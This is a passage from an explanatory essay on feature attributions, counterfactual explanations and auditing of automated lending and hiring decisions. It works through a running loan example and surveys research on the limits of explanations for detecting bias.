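φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the attribution for feature i, and M is the number of features. The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the expected score when only the features in S are known. The fraction in front is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i.

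When features interact, the contribution attributed to each depends on the order in which they are added. Suppose another lender deducts one point from applicants who both rent their home and have missed a payment, and the baseline is a homeowner who has never missed one. For a tenant who has missed a payment, the whole deduction is attributed to whichever fact is added second. Averaging the two orders gives −0.5 to each.

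The first lender's formula has no interactions, so the order makes no difference. Each attribution is the feature's weight multiplied by its distance from the average:

| Feature | Weight | Applicant's value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 2 | 0.2 | +0.4 |
| Debt | −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Postcode index | 1.5 | −0.4 | −0.6 |
| Total | | | −1.1 |

The total equals the applicant's score minus the baseline, which is 0 here. This holds for every model:

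φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x) − E[f(X)]

where E[f(X)] is the average output over the baseline population.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one way of dividing up the score has this property and two others. The second property is that a missing feature gets an attribution of zero. The third is that a feature's attribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. The exact values soon require a lot of computation, because 20 features already have more than a million subsets, so most software estimates them from a sample.

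### Counterfactual explanations: the smallest change that reverses the decision

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell propose explanations that an applicant can use without understanding the model. To find the smallest change that would reverse a decision, a program searches for an altered file x′ that minimises

λ × [f(x′) − y′]² + d(x, x′)

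The first term measures how far the new score is from the target y′, and the second measures how far the new file is from the real one. The program raises λ until the score is close enough to the target.

The choice of d determines which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person is from the median, and adding up the results. A change of £5,000 then counts for less in a feature that varies widely between people. Explanations found with this measure also tend to leave most features unchanged, which makes them easier to follow.

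The refused applicant would reach a score of 0 if she cut her debt from 0.9 to −0.2, since 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.6 = 0. But she could also get there by changing either of the other features:

| Change | From | To | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise income | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Raise postcode index | −0.4 | 0.33 | 0.73 |
| Cut debt | 0.9 | −0.2 | 1.10 |

The smallest single change is to income, assuming the three features have similar spreads. By straight-line distance, the nearest approved file would differ slightly from hers in all three, with an income of 0.50, debt of 0.75 and a postcode index of −0.17. The lender may still prefer to tell her about debt if she can pay off a loan more easily than she can get a raise. For this reason, Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

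Wachter and colleagues also tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. They asked what would have to change for each of five students to get an average prediction. With straight-line distance, some answers required impossible earlier grades, such as −1.6 or 8.4. With their preferred measure, every answer changed the exam score but not the earlier grades. The answers for the two Black students also changed their race to white.

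### What the applicant learns

The applicant learns from the attributions and the counterfactual that debt pulled her score furthest below the average, that her area also counted against her, and that she would get the loan if she paid off enough debt. If the lender has recorded her debt wrongly, she now knows that the mistake may be why she was refused.

She could easily misread the numbers, though. Her income has a positive attribution because it is slightly above average, yet earning more is her shortest route to approval. Her postcode index has a negative attribution because it is below average. A higher index would raise her score, so the negative attribution doesn't mean she should lower it.

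She also can't learn from the explanations whether her postcode stands in for her ethnicity. Suppose the lender uses the same formula in two cities. In the first, the average postcode index is the same for every ethnic group. In the second, a fifth of the applicants belong to a minority whose average index is −0.8, compared with 0.2 for everyone else. The postcode term alone puts minority applicants in the second city 1.5 points behind on average. An applicant with the same file would get the same attributions and counterfactuals in both cities. Finding the difference requires data on many applicants, including their ethnicity.

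Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that a counterfactual describes only some of the facts on which a decision depended. One that leaves someone's race unchanged is therefore no evidence that race was irrelevant, although one that changes it, as happened with the two Black law students, is evidence that the decision depended on race. They think large-scale statistical analysis is probably better at uncovering systematic bias than any explanation of individual decisions.

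### The choice of baseline and neighbourhood

The applicant's attributions compare her with the average applicant. The lender could instead compare her with the average *approved* applicant, who might have an income of 0.6, debt of −0.3 and a postcode index of 0.4. The attributions would then be −0.8 for income, −1.2 for debt and −1.2 for the postcode index. Her income now counts against her, and her area counts as much as her debt. Both sets of attributions are correct, because each sums to the difference between her score and the score of its baseline.

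*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that tables of personal or financial data rarely offer a neutral reference point, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median as the baseline can fundamentally change the attributions. In *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022), a baseline centred on the person being explained gave non-zero attributions only when the model was strongly curved. With the lender's formula, that baseline would give the applicant zero for every feature.

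When features are correlated, the explanation also depends on how the software fills in the features that are not in S when it calculates v(S). It can draw them from the whole population, or only from people who resemble the applicant on the features in S. The lender's three features are independent, so the choice doesn't affect them. But suppose the lender adds ethnicity to the explanation, although the formula ignores it, and take the extreme case of a city where ethnicity and postcode index match exactly. Drawing from the whole population gives −0.6 to the postcode index and 0 to ethnicity. Drawing from similar people gives −0.3 to each. The first result shows what the formula uses, and the second shows what each fact reveals about the score. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) works through a similar case, in which a feature with a weight of zero gets as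 much credit as one the model uses.

Someone must also decide which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, report that explanations of a model's probability, its log-odds and its final yes-or-no decision can disagree about which feature matters most, and even about whether a feature helped or hurt. This can happen with the lender's formula. If the three features follow bell curves, the lender approves half of all applicants, so the attributions for a refusal must sum to −0.5. They come to about −0.04 for income, −0.25 for debt and −0.21 for the postcode index. The applicant's above-average income raised her score but slightly hurt her chance of approval, because it was still too low. About 23% of people with her debt and postcode index earn enough for approval, and adding her income to the calculation removes that 23% chance.

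The proof that Shapley values are unique holds once someone has chosen how to calculate v(S), but it does not show how to make that choice (*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, 2026). *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) therefore slightly overstates the problem when it concludes that different versions give such different results that the proof becomes meaningless. Because the results depend on that choice, an attribution is incomplete without a stated baseline.

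LIME depends in a similar way on its neighbourhood. Suppose a model deducts one point when debt passes 1.0 and otherwise ignores debt. For an applicant with debt of 0.9, LIME gives debt a weight of zero if the neighbourhood runs from 0.85 to 0.95, and about −1.4 if it runs from 0.4 to 1.4 and all points count equally. From the narrower neighbourhood, she would conclude that debt is irrelevant, even though a small loan could push her past 1.0 and lose her a point.

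### Different methods, different explanations

Even for the simple formula, LIME and SHAP rank different features as most important. LIME's weights (2, −1 and 1.5) put income first and debt last, while SHAP's attributions (0.4, −0.9 and −0.6) put debt first and income last. Both are correct, because LIME measures how quickly the score would change with each feature, and SHAP measures how much each feature contributed to the difference between the applicant's score and the average.

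Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, measured how often such conflicts occur. They first interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these tools. Twenty-two said they almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. Most didn't mind if the numbers differed, because they knew the methods use different scales, but they did mind when the methods named different top features, ranked them differently or disagreed about whether a feature helped or hurt. One interviewee had seen both an explanation in which a bankruptcy contributed to a loan refusal and an explanation in which it counted against the refusal.

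The researchers turned these complaints into measures. One is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Stricter measures count a shared feature only if it has the same rank, the same sign or both. For the refused applicant, LIME and SHAP have one of their top two features in common, the postcode index. Both rank it second but give it opposite signs, so their agreement on the strictest measure is zero.

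Krishna and colleagues applied six explanation methods to several kinds of models. One was a neural network trained on seven facts about each defendant to predict whether COMPAS, a risk program used in US courts, would rate them as high-risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants, so features near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. Disagreement was generally worse on a set of German credit applications with 20 features, and it was at least as bad for neural networks as for simpler models. On news articles, where every word is a feature, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of the top words.

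Some of this disagreement is harmless, as it was for the refused applicant, because the methods answer different questions. Gradients, which measure how fast the output changes with each feature, consistently agreed with a smoothed version of themselves and consistently disagreed with methods that also account for each feature's distance from a baseline. But an analyst with two conflicting explanations of a neural network can't easily tell whether the methods answered different questions or one of them failed.

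In an online study, people who work with explanation tools saw conflicting explanations and said which they would trust. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know what to do. When they disagreed with neither explanation and picked one, they often chose the same method, especially SHAP. A lender could take advantage of such conflicts by choosing the explanation that suits it, but the problem of choosing between them exists even when everyone is honest.

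*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. This might spare analysts some confusion, but two methods can agree and still be wrong if both miss the same thing.

### Limits on what an attribution can reveal

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some attributions can be useless for predicting a model's behaviour even when the software computes them perfectly. Their main theorem applies to methods with two properties. First, the attributions sum to the output minus the average output over the baseline. Second, if the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own term. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the baseline to the input.

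The theorem also requires the feature to vary continuously and part of the baseline to lie outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about. It assumes the user knows only that the model belongs to a class flexible enough to include functions made of a few straight-line pieces. Neural networks of reasonable size are usually flexible enough.

Suppose that an applicant wants to know whether a little less debt would raise her score or lower it, and that she has only the attributions to go on. Whatever rule she uses to decide,

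specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the chance that her rule gives the right answer when the first possibility is true, and sensitivity is the chance that it does when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case among the models she can't rule out. A coin flip scores 50% on each, and a rule that always gives the same answer scores 100% on one and 0% on the other. By the theorem, no rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better trade-off than these two.

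In a model with one feature, the attribution is f(x) − E[f(X)], the model's output for the applicant minus its average output. This doesn't show whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the output. Two models could both give the applicant's debt an attribution of −0.5, even though paying off a little of it would help her under one model and hurt her under the other.

A worst-case theorem doesn't show how often attributions mislead people in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten neural networks on each dataset and checked whether the sign and size of an attribution predicted whether raising a feature would increase the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every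 method was close to chance.

These experiments are good evidence against inferring the direction of a feature's effect from the sign of its SHAP attribution. This practice is common, and Bilodeau and colleagues cite published work that does it. The experiments are weaker evidence against using SHAP to compare someone with a stated baseline. On the lender's formula, the attributions are exact, but inferring direction from sign would give the wrong answer for everyone whose value is below average, as with the refused applicant's postcode index.

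*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a more recent preprint, concerns features that rise and fall together, such as an applicant's income and the value of their home. Of two equally accurate models, one may rely more on income and the other more on home value. The preprint argues that no method can then rank the features in a way that is faithful to the model, stays the same across equally good models, and always puts one feature above the other. The main reason given for refusing an applicant could therefore change when the lender retrains its model, even if the decision doesn't.

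### When does an explanation add information?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask what an explanation adds to what its recipient already knew. Suppose the applicant knows her score and the general class of model the lender uses. The explanation may rule out some models in that class. Günther and colleagues call it informative only if the remaining models are less flexible as a group than before. They measure flexibility by Rademacher complexity, which is how well the group can fit random labels.

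If the refused applicant knows that the lender uses a weighted sum, she can recover the whole formula from her SHAP values by dividing each attribution by her own value for that feature (0.4 ÷ 0.2 = 2, −0.9 ÷ 0.9 = −1 and −0.6 ÷ −0.4 = 1.5). Without any knowledge of the model, she can't tell from the same three numbers how it would treat someone with slightly less debt, because they fit countless models that could treat that person differently.

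Günther and colleagues prove results of this kind for several methods. In the table, a decision tree is a model that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, and its depth is the largest number of tests it applies to any one person.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any smooth function | its slope is limited and changes slowly |
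| SHAP values | a decision tree of any depth | the tree's depth has a known limit |
| Some counterfactual | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | the tree's depth has a known limit, or the score can't change faster than a known rate and the lender reports the counterfactual's score |
| The nearest counterfactual | (informative even for these large classes) | the lender guarantees that no closer one exists |

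The last row differs because the nearest counterfactual describes a whole region. The closest file the lender would approve is 0.41 away from the applicant's in straight-line distance, so the lender would refuse every file closer than that. The advice to cut her debt to −0.2 covers only one other file. In practice, software searches for a nearby file with a different outcome, which may not be the nearest.

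These results hold for perfectly computed explanations from an honest developer. Günther and colleagues therefore find it hard to imagine that current post-hoc methods could be appropriate for auditing, regulation or other high-risk uses, unless the developer also shows that the model is simple or that the explanation holds for similar cases. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that the second option can limit how much predictions vary between similar cases. The developer reports the SHAP values, a region around the applicant, and a limit on how much each value can vary within it. If the applicant's predicted chance of repaying is 30% and the limits add up to 10 percentage points, everyone in the region must have a prediction between 20% and 40%. A lender that requires 50% would refuse all of them.

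One objection to this standard is that the applicant may only want to know why she was refused, not how the model treats other people. Günther and colleagues reply that the methods themselves test the model on other inputs, so it is fair to ask what the results reveal about those inputs. But their definition can also exclude explanations that are true and specific. If a model is a sum of one-feature terms, SHAP gives each term's exact contribution compared with its average. Günther and colleagues still class this explanation as uninformative when the terms can be trees of any depth. It would show an applicant how her score was made up, but wouldn't let her predict what would happen if she paid off some debt.

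### Simpler models and narrower questions

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argues that explaining opaque models is likely to perpetuate bad practices, and that developers should instead build models people can understand from the start. The lender's formula is such a model. Anyone who has it can calculate the applicant's score and test any change to her file. The explanation matches the model exactly because the formula is both.

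The main dispute is over accuracy. Lundberg and Lee developed SHAP partly because the most accurate models for large datasets are often too complex for even experts to interpret. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether high-stakes decisions ever require an opaque model, and says that most people never try to build an interpretable one. Developers can settle this only by building both and comparing them in each case. Trying to build an interpretable model seems worthwhile for a lender with a few dozen meaningful features. It is much less promising for images, where a single pixel means nothing by itself. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that a weighted sum can also become unreadable if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to it.

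An interpretable model can still be unfair. Wachter and colleagues cite a study in which relying mainly on features that people considered fair made algorithms less accurate and slightly more racially biased.

Even when a lender uses an opaque model, it can reliably answer a narrow question. If the applicant asks whether she would have been approved with debt of −0.2, the lender can change that number, run the model once and tell her. The answer is correct for any model that always gives the same output for the same input, however complicated the model is, and a regulator with access to the model can check it the same way.

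Other questions take more runs. To find out whether small changes in a feature affect the score at all, Bilodeau and colleagues suggest simply trying many values. If the output can't change by more than L for each unit of change in the feature, n random trials within a distance δ will detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and will never report an effect that doesn't exist. With L = 1, a 1% effect and changes of up to 5%, five trials are enough for a 92% chance of detection. The number grows very quickly when the effect depends on several features at once: for ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues put it at roughly 20,000.

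## Can explanations of single cases be added up into a picture of the whole system?

An explanation of one applicant's loan decision can't show how a lender treats women or people from a particular part of town. But a regulator could collect explanations from thousands of applicants and try to combine them by reading a few well-chosen ones, averaging them all, or comparing the averages for different groups.

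### Choosing a few cases to read

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin proposed a way to choose the cases in the same paper as LIME. Nobody can read thousands of explanations, so their software looks for a small set that covers the features that matter most. It gives each feature j an importance

Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|)

where Wᵢⱼ is the weight that LIME gives feature j in case i. It then adds cases one at a time, always picking the one that covers the most importance not yet covered.

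This works well for text because every document contains different words, so ten varied posts reveal more of a classifier's behaviour than ten similar ones. It helps much less with the lender in the running example, whose formula is 2 × income − debt + 1.5 × postcode index. LIME gives every applicant those same three weights, so the first case covers every feature. The regulator would learn the weights from one file, but nothing about who applies.

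The chosen cases also can't be used to estimate how often decisions are troubling. The software picks them for the features they involve, not for how common they are, so three troubling explanations out of ten don't mean that 30% of decisions are troubling.

### Averaging the attributions

If the regulator has SHAP attributions for everyone, she can average them. The plain average is useless when the baseline is the average applicant, because the positive and negative values for each feature cancel out. Analysts usually average the values without their signs instead. If the lender's three features follow bell curves, this gives about 1.6 for income, 1.2 for the postcode index and 0.8 for debt.

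The result ranks the model's inputs by how much they affect its output across all applicants. Like a single applicant's attributions, the ranking doesn't show whether the model puts any group at a disadvantage.

To see a difference between groups, the regulator has to average the signed attributions within each group. Suppose applicants belong to two equal-sized groups, A and B, with the same distributions of income and debt. The mean postcode index is +0.2 in group A and −0.2 in group B, so the mean postcode attributions are 1.5 × 0.2 = 0.3 and 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3. The difference of 0.6 is the whole gap in mean score, since nothing else differs.

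This works for any model. Each person's attributions sum to their score minus the baseline, and the baseline cancels when one group's average is subtracted from the other's:

Σᵢ (E[φᵢ | A] − E[φᵢ | B]) = E[f(X) | A] − E[f(X) | B]

The baseline has to be the same for both groups. If the lender compared each applicant with the average of their own group, the attributions would sum to zero on average in both groups, and the gap would disappear from the explanations.

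### From scores to approvals

A gap of 0.6 in mean score doesn't tell the regulator how many more people from group A get loans. That depends on how many applicants have scores close to the threshold. With bell-curve features, the same two groups and the same formula give these results at two thresholds:

| Score required | Group A approved | Group B approved | Gap | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
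| 0 | 54.5% | 45.5% | 8.9 points | 0.84 |
| 5 | 4.0% | 2.4% | 1.6 points | 0.60 |

The lender would meet the four-fifths rule at the lower threshold and fail it at the higher one, even though the attributions for each person's score would be the same.

Two groups can even have the same mean score when their approval rates are far apart. Suppose everyone in one group scores 0.5, while in the other 90% score −0.5 and 10% score 9.5. Both means are 0.5, but a lender that approves scores above 0 would approve all of the first group and 10% of the second.

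The regulator can avoid this problem by explaining the decision instead of the score, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0. The attributions then sum to the decision minus the overall approval rate, so the groups' average sums differ by exactly the gap in approval rates. With a threshold of 0, the postcode index would account for all 8.9 points of that gap.

But to do this she needs every applicant's decision and group, and with those she could have measured the gap without any explanations. The attributions also divide the gap among the features, which is useful to a lender that wants to reduce it, but this division depends on the same choices of baseline and method as any single attribution.

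### Using explanations to ask fewer questions

Explanations could also save an auditor work. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) models an auditor who sends a company one input at a time and receives a decision and an explanation for each. The auditor knows the type of model the company uses, such as a weighted sum or a decision tree, but not its details. The company answers truthfully.

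The auditor wants to know whether the model is sensitive to one feature, such as the postcode index. Yadav and colleagues consider pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature, and let s be the share of pairs in which the decision differs. A successful auditor always answers "no" if s is zero, and answers "yes" with a probability of at least 1 − δ if s is greater than ε. Either answer is allowed for values in between.

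Without explanations, the auditor can test random pairs. By the rule of three, she needs about 300 pairs to have a 95% chance of detecting a feature that affects 1% of pairs.

If the system uses a weighted sum, one query for the nearest counterfactual is enough to find the relative weights, because the smallest change that crosses the threshold changes each feature in proportion to its weight. For the refused applicant in the running example, the nearest approved file has 0.30 more income, 0.15 less debt and a postcode index 0.23 higher, so the weights are in the ratio 2 to −1 to 1.5. If the formula ignored postcodes, the postcode index would not have changed.

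Other explanations help less. An anchor is a region around the applicant in which everyone, or nearly everyone, gets the same decision. For her, it might be "income of at most 0.3, debt of at least 0.8 and a postcode index of at most 0". Yadav and colleagues give these limits on the number of queries:

| Type of model | Explanation | Queries in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Nearest counterfactual | 1 |
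| Weighted sum | Anchor | About as many as without explanations; grows with the number of features |
| Decision tree | The path of tests that led to the decision | Grows in proportion to the number of nodes in the tree |

A truthful anchor doesn't help in the worst case, because it may cover only cases whose decisions the auditor could already have worked out. But in experiments, typical anchors significantly reduced the number of queries, and auditing a tree took far fewer queries than the tree had nodes.

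The general method comes from active learning, in which a program chooses which examples to ask about. The auditor keeps a list of all the models consistent with the answers so far. She asks the question whose least helpful answer would still eliminate the most models, and stops when all the remaining models give the same verdict.

Combining explanations this way is better than averaging them, because each one narrows down what the model could be. In the lender's case, the nearest approved file lies exactly on the threshold, so the auditor can use it and the direction of the changes to work out the whole decision rule, not just the effect of postcodes. She could then apply the rule to any set of applicants and calculate the approval gap.

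The saving depends on the auditor knowing that the model is a weighted sum, which most models that need explaining are not. It also depends on having the nearest counterfactual, which most software doesn't guarantee to find. The company has to be honest too, and *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) finds that checking this by pooling explanations can take an impractically large number of queries. Even a correct finding that a model is sensitive to postcodes doesn't show that it treats two groups differently on average.

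### Regulating a lender through a short summary

A regulator who can choose what to look at may not need to reconstruct the model. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) study a regulator who can't take in a lender's whole model and sees only a summary of it. The summary is made by fitting a weighted sum of a few variables to the model's predictions for many borrowers. It explains the model as a whole rather than any one decision, but as with explanations of single decisions, the problem is how much it leaves out.

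The regulator decides which variables go into the summary and what their weights must be. The lender can choose any model that produces those weights. In the theory, the lender ends up with

final model = the regulator's weights on the chosen variables + the lender's own preference for everything else

so the choice of variables is crucial. Suppose the summary of the running example can contain only one variable. Income accounts for 55% of the variation in scores, more than either of the others, so it gives the best general summary. But groups A and B have the same incomes, and a regulator who controlled only the weight on income could do nothing about the gap. She should choose the postcode index.

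Blattner and colleagues prove more generally that the best summary for the regulator uses the variables that best predict the difference between the model she wants and the one the lender wants. If she is concerned about a gap between groups, these are the variables that best predict which group a borrower belongs to. They call such a summary a targeted explainer, in contrast to an "agnostic" one that describes the model as fully as possible.

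They also ask when the regulator should simply insist on a simple model. If f is the lender's preferred model and f* is the regulator's, a complex model with a restricted summary is better for her when

min E[(f − f* − summary₁)²] < min E[(f* − summary₂)²]

Each summary is a weighted sum of a few variables, and each minimum is taken over those weights. In words, the disagreement between lender and regulator must be easier to summarise than the regulator's ideal model.

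To test this, they used about 300,000 credit files of Americans who opened a credit card in 2012. The lender's complex model used 518 variables to predict whether the borrower would repay over the next 24 months, and the summaries used five. The simple models were weighted sums of five variables. They assumed that the lender approves anyone with a predicted chance of repayment of at least 85%. The gaps below are in percentage points and favour borrowers who don't belong to a racial or ethnic minority:

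| Lender's model | Gap in approvals | Gap in average prediction | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, unrestricted | 4.55 | 10.13 | 0.0934 |
| Complex, general summary restricted | 0.87 | 4.56 | 0.1025 |
| Complex, targeted summary restricted | 0.04 | 3.98 | 0.1031 |
| Simple, chosen by the lender | 1.79 | 6.20 | 0.1103 |
| Simple, chosen by the regulator | 1.00 | 3.48 | 0.1142 |

Targeting nearly eliminated the approval gap, and the restricted complex models predicted repayment better than either simple model. The general summary mostly contained variables about past missed payments, while the targeted one included more about access to credit, such as the borrower's average card limit.

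The advantage of targeting is smaller than the approval figures suggest, though. The gap in average predictions was only about 0.6 points smaller with targeting than with the general summary. The regulator's simple model has a smaller gap in predictions than the targeted model but a larger gap in approvals, so the targeted model's near-zero gap in approvals may depend on the 85% threshold.

Blattner and colleagues found much less benefit from targeting when the regulator worried about a recession instead of discrimination. The variables that predict default in a recession are similar to those that predict it in general, so the two kinds of summary were nearly equally good. Targeting helps when the cause of the regulator's concern differs from the main drivers of the prediction.

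The regulator in this study has the borrowers' data and can work out her own ideal model, which she needs to set the weights. If she also knows each borrower's group, then according to the theory, the best explanation for detecting a disparity is the average prediction for each group, which is what an ordinary audit measures.

### Adding up individual decisions in hiring

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, tries to get a group result from individual decisions by changing each applicant's file. The software divides the inputs into qualifications and protected attributes, such as sex, along with their close stand-ins. It replaces the protected ones with the values of a privileged group, leaves the qualifications alone, and scores the file again. The shift for applicant x is

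Δ(x) = s(x) − s(x′)

where s is the score and x′ is the altered file. A negative shift means that the protected attributes lowered the score. The software flags the decision if the altered file would have had a different outcome.

Barach had no access to a commercial hiring tool and instead trained two models on public data. The first uses Adult, a set of US census records, and counts an income above $50,000 as advancing to the next stage. It treats sex, race and being 40 or over as protected attributes, and education, working hours and type of employment as qualifications. The second uses the COMPAS data on defendants, with race as the protected attribute.

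Barach claims that the individual shifts add up to reproduce the disparity between groups. The results support this much better for Adult than for COMPAS:

| | Adult, by sex | Adult, by race | COMPAS, by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in average shift (score points) | 15.44 | 7.87 | 1.21 |
| Gap in favourable decisions (percentage points) | 17.0 | 8.7 | 27.2 |
| Impact ratio | 0.078 | 0.386 | 0.645 |
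| Impact ratio after reversing flagged decisions | 0.449 | 0.582 | 0.703 |

The first two rows have different units, so the close match for Adult could be partly luck. Reversing the flagged decisions is a better test because it measures the effect on outcomes. The published rates imply that this would reduce the gap between men and women in Adult from 17 points to about 4.5, but the gap between white and Black defendants in COMPAS only from 27 to about 23. Most of the disparity in the COMPAS model comes through other inputs, such as age and previous offences.

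Barach acknowledges that qualifications can be correlated with protected attributes, and that this is why the corrected impact ratios stay below 0.80. The correlation also limits the claim that explanations of single cases can be added up, because the average shifts in Barach's formula give only the part of the score gap that comes from the inputs the auditor changed.

The lender's formula shows how much depends on that choice. It doesn't use ethnicity, so if A and B are ethnic groups, changing an applicant's ethnicity never shifts the score, and the 0.6 gap in mean score goes undetected. If the auditor counts the postcode index as a stand-in for ethnicity and sets it to 0.2 for everyone, the average shift is 0 in group A and −0.6 in group B, which recovers the whole gap. If group B also had more debt and the auditor counted debt as a qualification, the shifts would leave out that part of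 the gap. The auditor has to decide what counts as a stand-in before calculating the shifts, and can't settle this from the data.

The individual shifts also become harder to interpret. A woman from group B who lives in a highly rated area would get a positive shift, as if her ethnicity had helped her.

Barach's baseline also has a problem on the Adult data, because reversing all the flagged decisions would narrow the gap mainly by rejecting people. The software flagged 8.0% of all decisions. Only 0.9% of all decisions were rejections that would have become advances with the "privileged" attributes, while 7.1% were advances that would have become rejections. That 7.1% includes more than half of everyone who advanced. One possible reason is that the study counts people aged 40 and over as disadvantaged, although older people often earn more.

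The method helps a reviewer with limited time find cases worth reading. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest shifts would find 55% of the wrongly rejected applicants, compared with 6% if the reviewer chose cases by group. The two scores already identify every such applicant exactly, so the reviewer could do even better by using them directly.

An earlier version of the method ranked decisions by the share of the total attribution that came from protected attributes. This ranking did worse than chance at finding the decisions that those attributes had changed. It did not account for how close each applicant was to the threshold. Average attributions also leave this out, which makes them a poor guide to approval rates.

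### Flaws that nobody was looking for

All of these methods start from a suspicion about a particular feature or group. Explanations would be more valuable if they could also reveal a flaw no one had thought of, as LIME did when it showed that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this by deliberately training models with flaws. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and marked the training images of one class with a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the mark to other images moved more than 85% of them into that class, and as normal if none of the marks moved more than 10%.

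The researchers then compared explanations of the flawed and normal models. They used feature attributions, which highlight parts of an image, as well as methods that measure the influence of a concept chosen by the user or list the training images that mattered most. When the researchers knew what to look for, attributions and concepts could detect the tag and the stripes but were less effective for the blur. When the examiner had only ordinary images without the mark, none of the methods could conclusively distinguish a flawed model from a normal one.

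This is a problem for pooling, because collecting more explanations doesn't help if none of the cases contains whatever triggers the flaw. On images that did contain a mark, attributions could also falsely suggest that a normal model relied on it.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Some saw explanations and others saw only the model's predictions. None of the explanations helped participants recognise a flawed model if they had not been told about possible flaws. Among those who had been told, only the concept method helped, and only when the flaw involved visible marks.

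*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to measure whether any type of explanation can detect an unknown flaw, and argues that some may be effective. But a good score doesn't mean that a person looking at the explanation would notice the flaw, and the study with 200 participants gives reason to doubt that they would.

Once an examiner suspects that the hospital tag affects the diagnosis, she may not need an explanation. She can paste the tag onto a few hundred X-rays and count how often the diagnosis changes, which is how Adebayo and colleagues confirmed the flaws in their models.

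## Does a person affected by a decision need an explanation or an audit?

A woman whose loan application has failed usually can't run the lender's model to test a suspicion, as a regulator with access to it could. She depends on what the lender tells her or what an auditor publishes, and people disagree about which she needs.

### The case for judging outcomes

The computer scientist Oren Etzioni and the data scientist Michael Li argued for audits in a 2019 *Wired* article, "High-Stakes AI Decisions Need to Be Automatically Audited". They doubted that anyone could explain a large neural network both accurately and simply. Instead, they wanted outside auditors to run many hypothetical cases through a system, much as in a paired test. The auditors would not have to look inside the model, so the company could keep it secret.

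Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, reaches a similar conclusion from the philosophy of explanation. She assumes that explaining a decision means, at least in part, identifying something that made a difference to it. Suppose a bank tells a mortgage applicant that her short loan history made the difference. The bank might use loan history because it shows how responsibly people borrow, or because it correlates with wealth, which is arguably a less fair basis. The applicant needs to know the bank's reason to judge whether it treated her fairly.

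Taylor doubts that people can get such reasons. A model has no motives, so it can't give reasons for what it did. The company that uses the model has reasons but often keeps them secret. A general right to them would also force banks, social media companies and governments to reveal far more than anyone ever asked bank managers to reveal. She therefore recommends judging systems by their outcomes. If a system consistently favours the rich, people can object to it without knowing why it does.

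Information about outcomes works better for complaints about a system than for one person's problem. Taylor herself says it is unclear how well it can serve each purpose that explanations were meant to serve. The lender's 55% refusal rate for women might persuade an applicant to try another bank, but she can't learn from it whether to pay off debt or correct a mistake in her file. A law could also make companies less secretive, and Taylor accepts that people could reasonably ask a more open company for its reasons.

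### What people can do with an explanation

Vredenburgh (2022) argues in *The Right to Explanation* that people need explanations to stand up for themselves. In one of her examples, Washington, D.C., used a model called IMPACT to help decide which teachers to fire. The teachers couldn't find anyone to explain the firings. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it couldn't explain.

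Vredenburgh calls the interest at stake "informed self-advocacy". It includes having a say in the rules, planning how to meet them, and contesting mistakes or unfair treatment. She accepts that an interest supports a right only if it is important, widely shared and under threat. The right must also protect that interest better than the alternatives, without imposing burdens that anyone could reasonably reject. Her argument covers institutions that have power over people who can't realistically avoid them.

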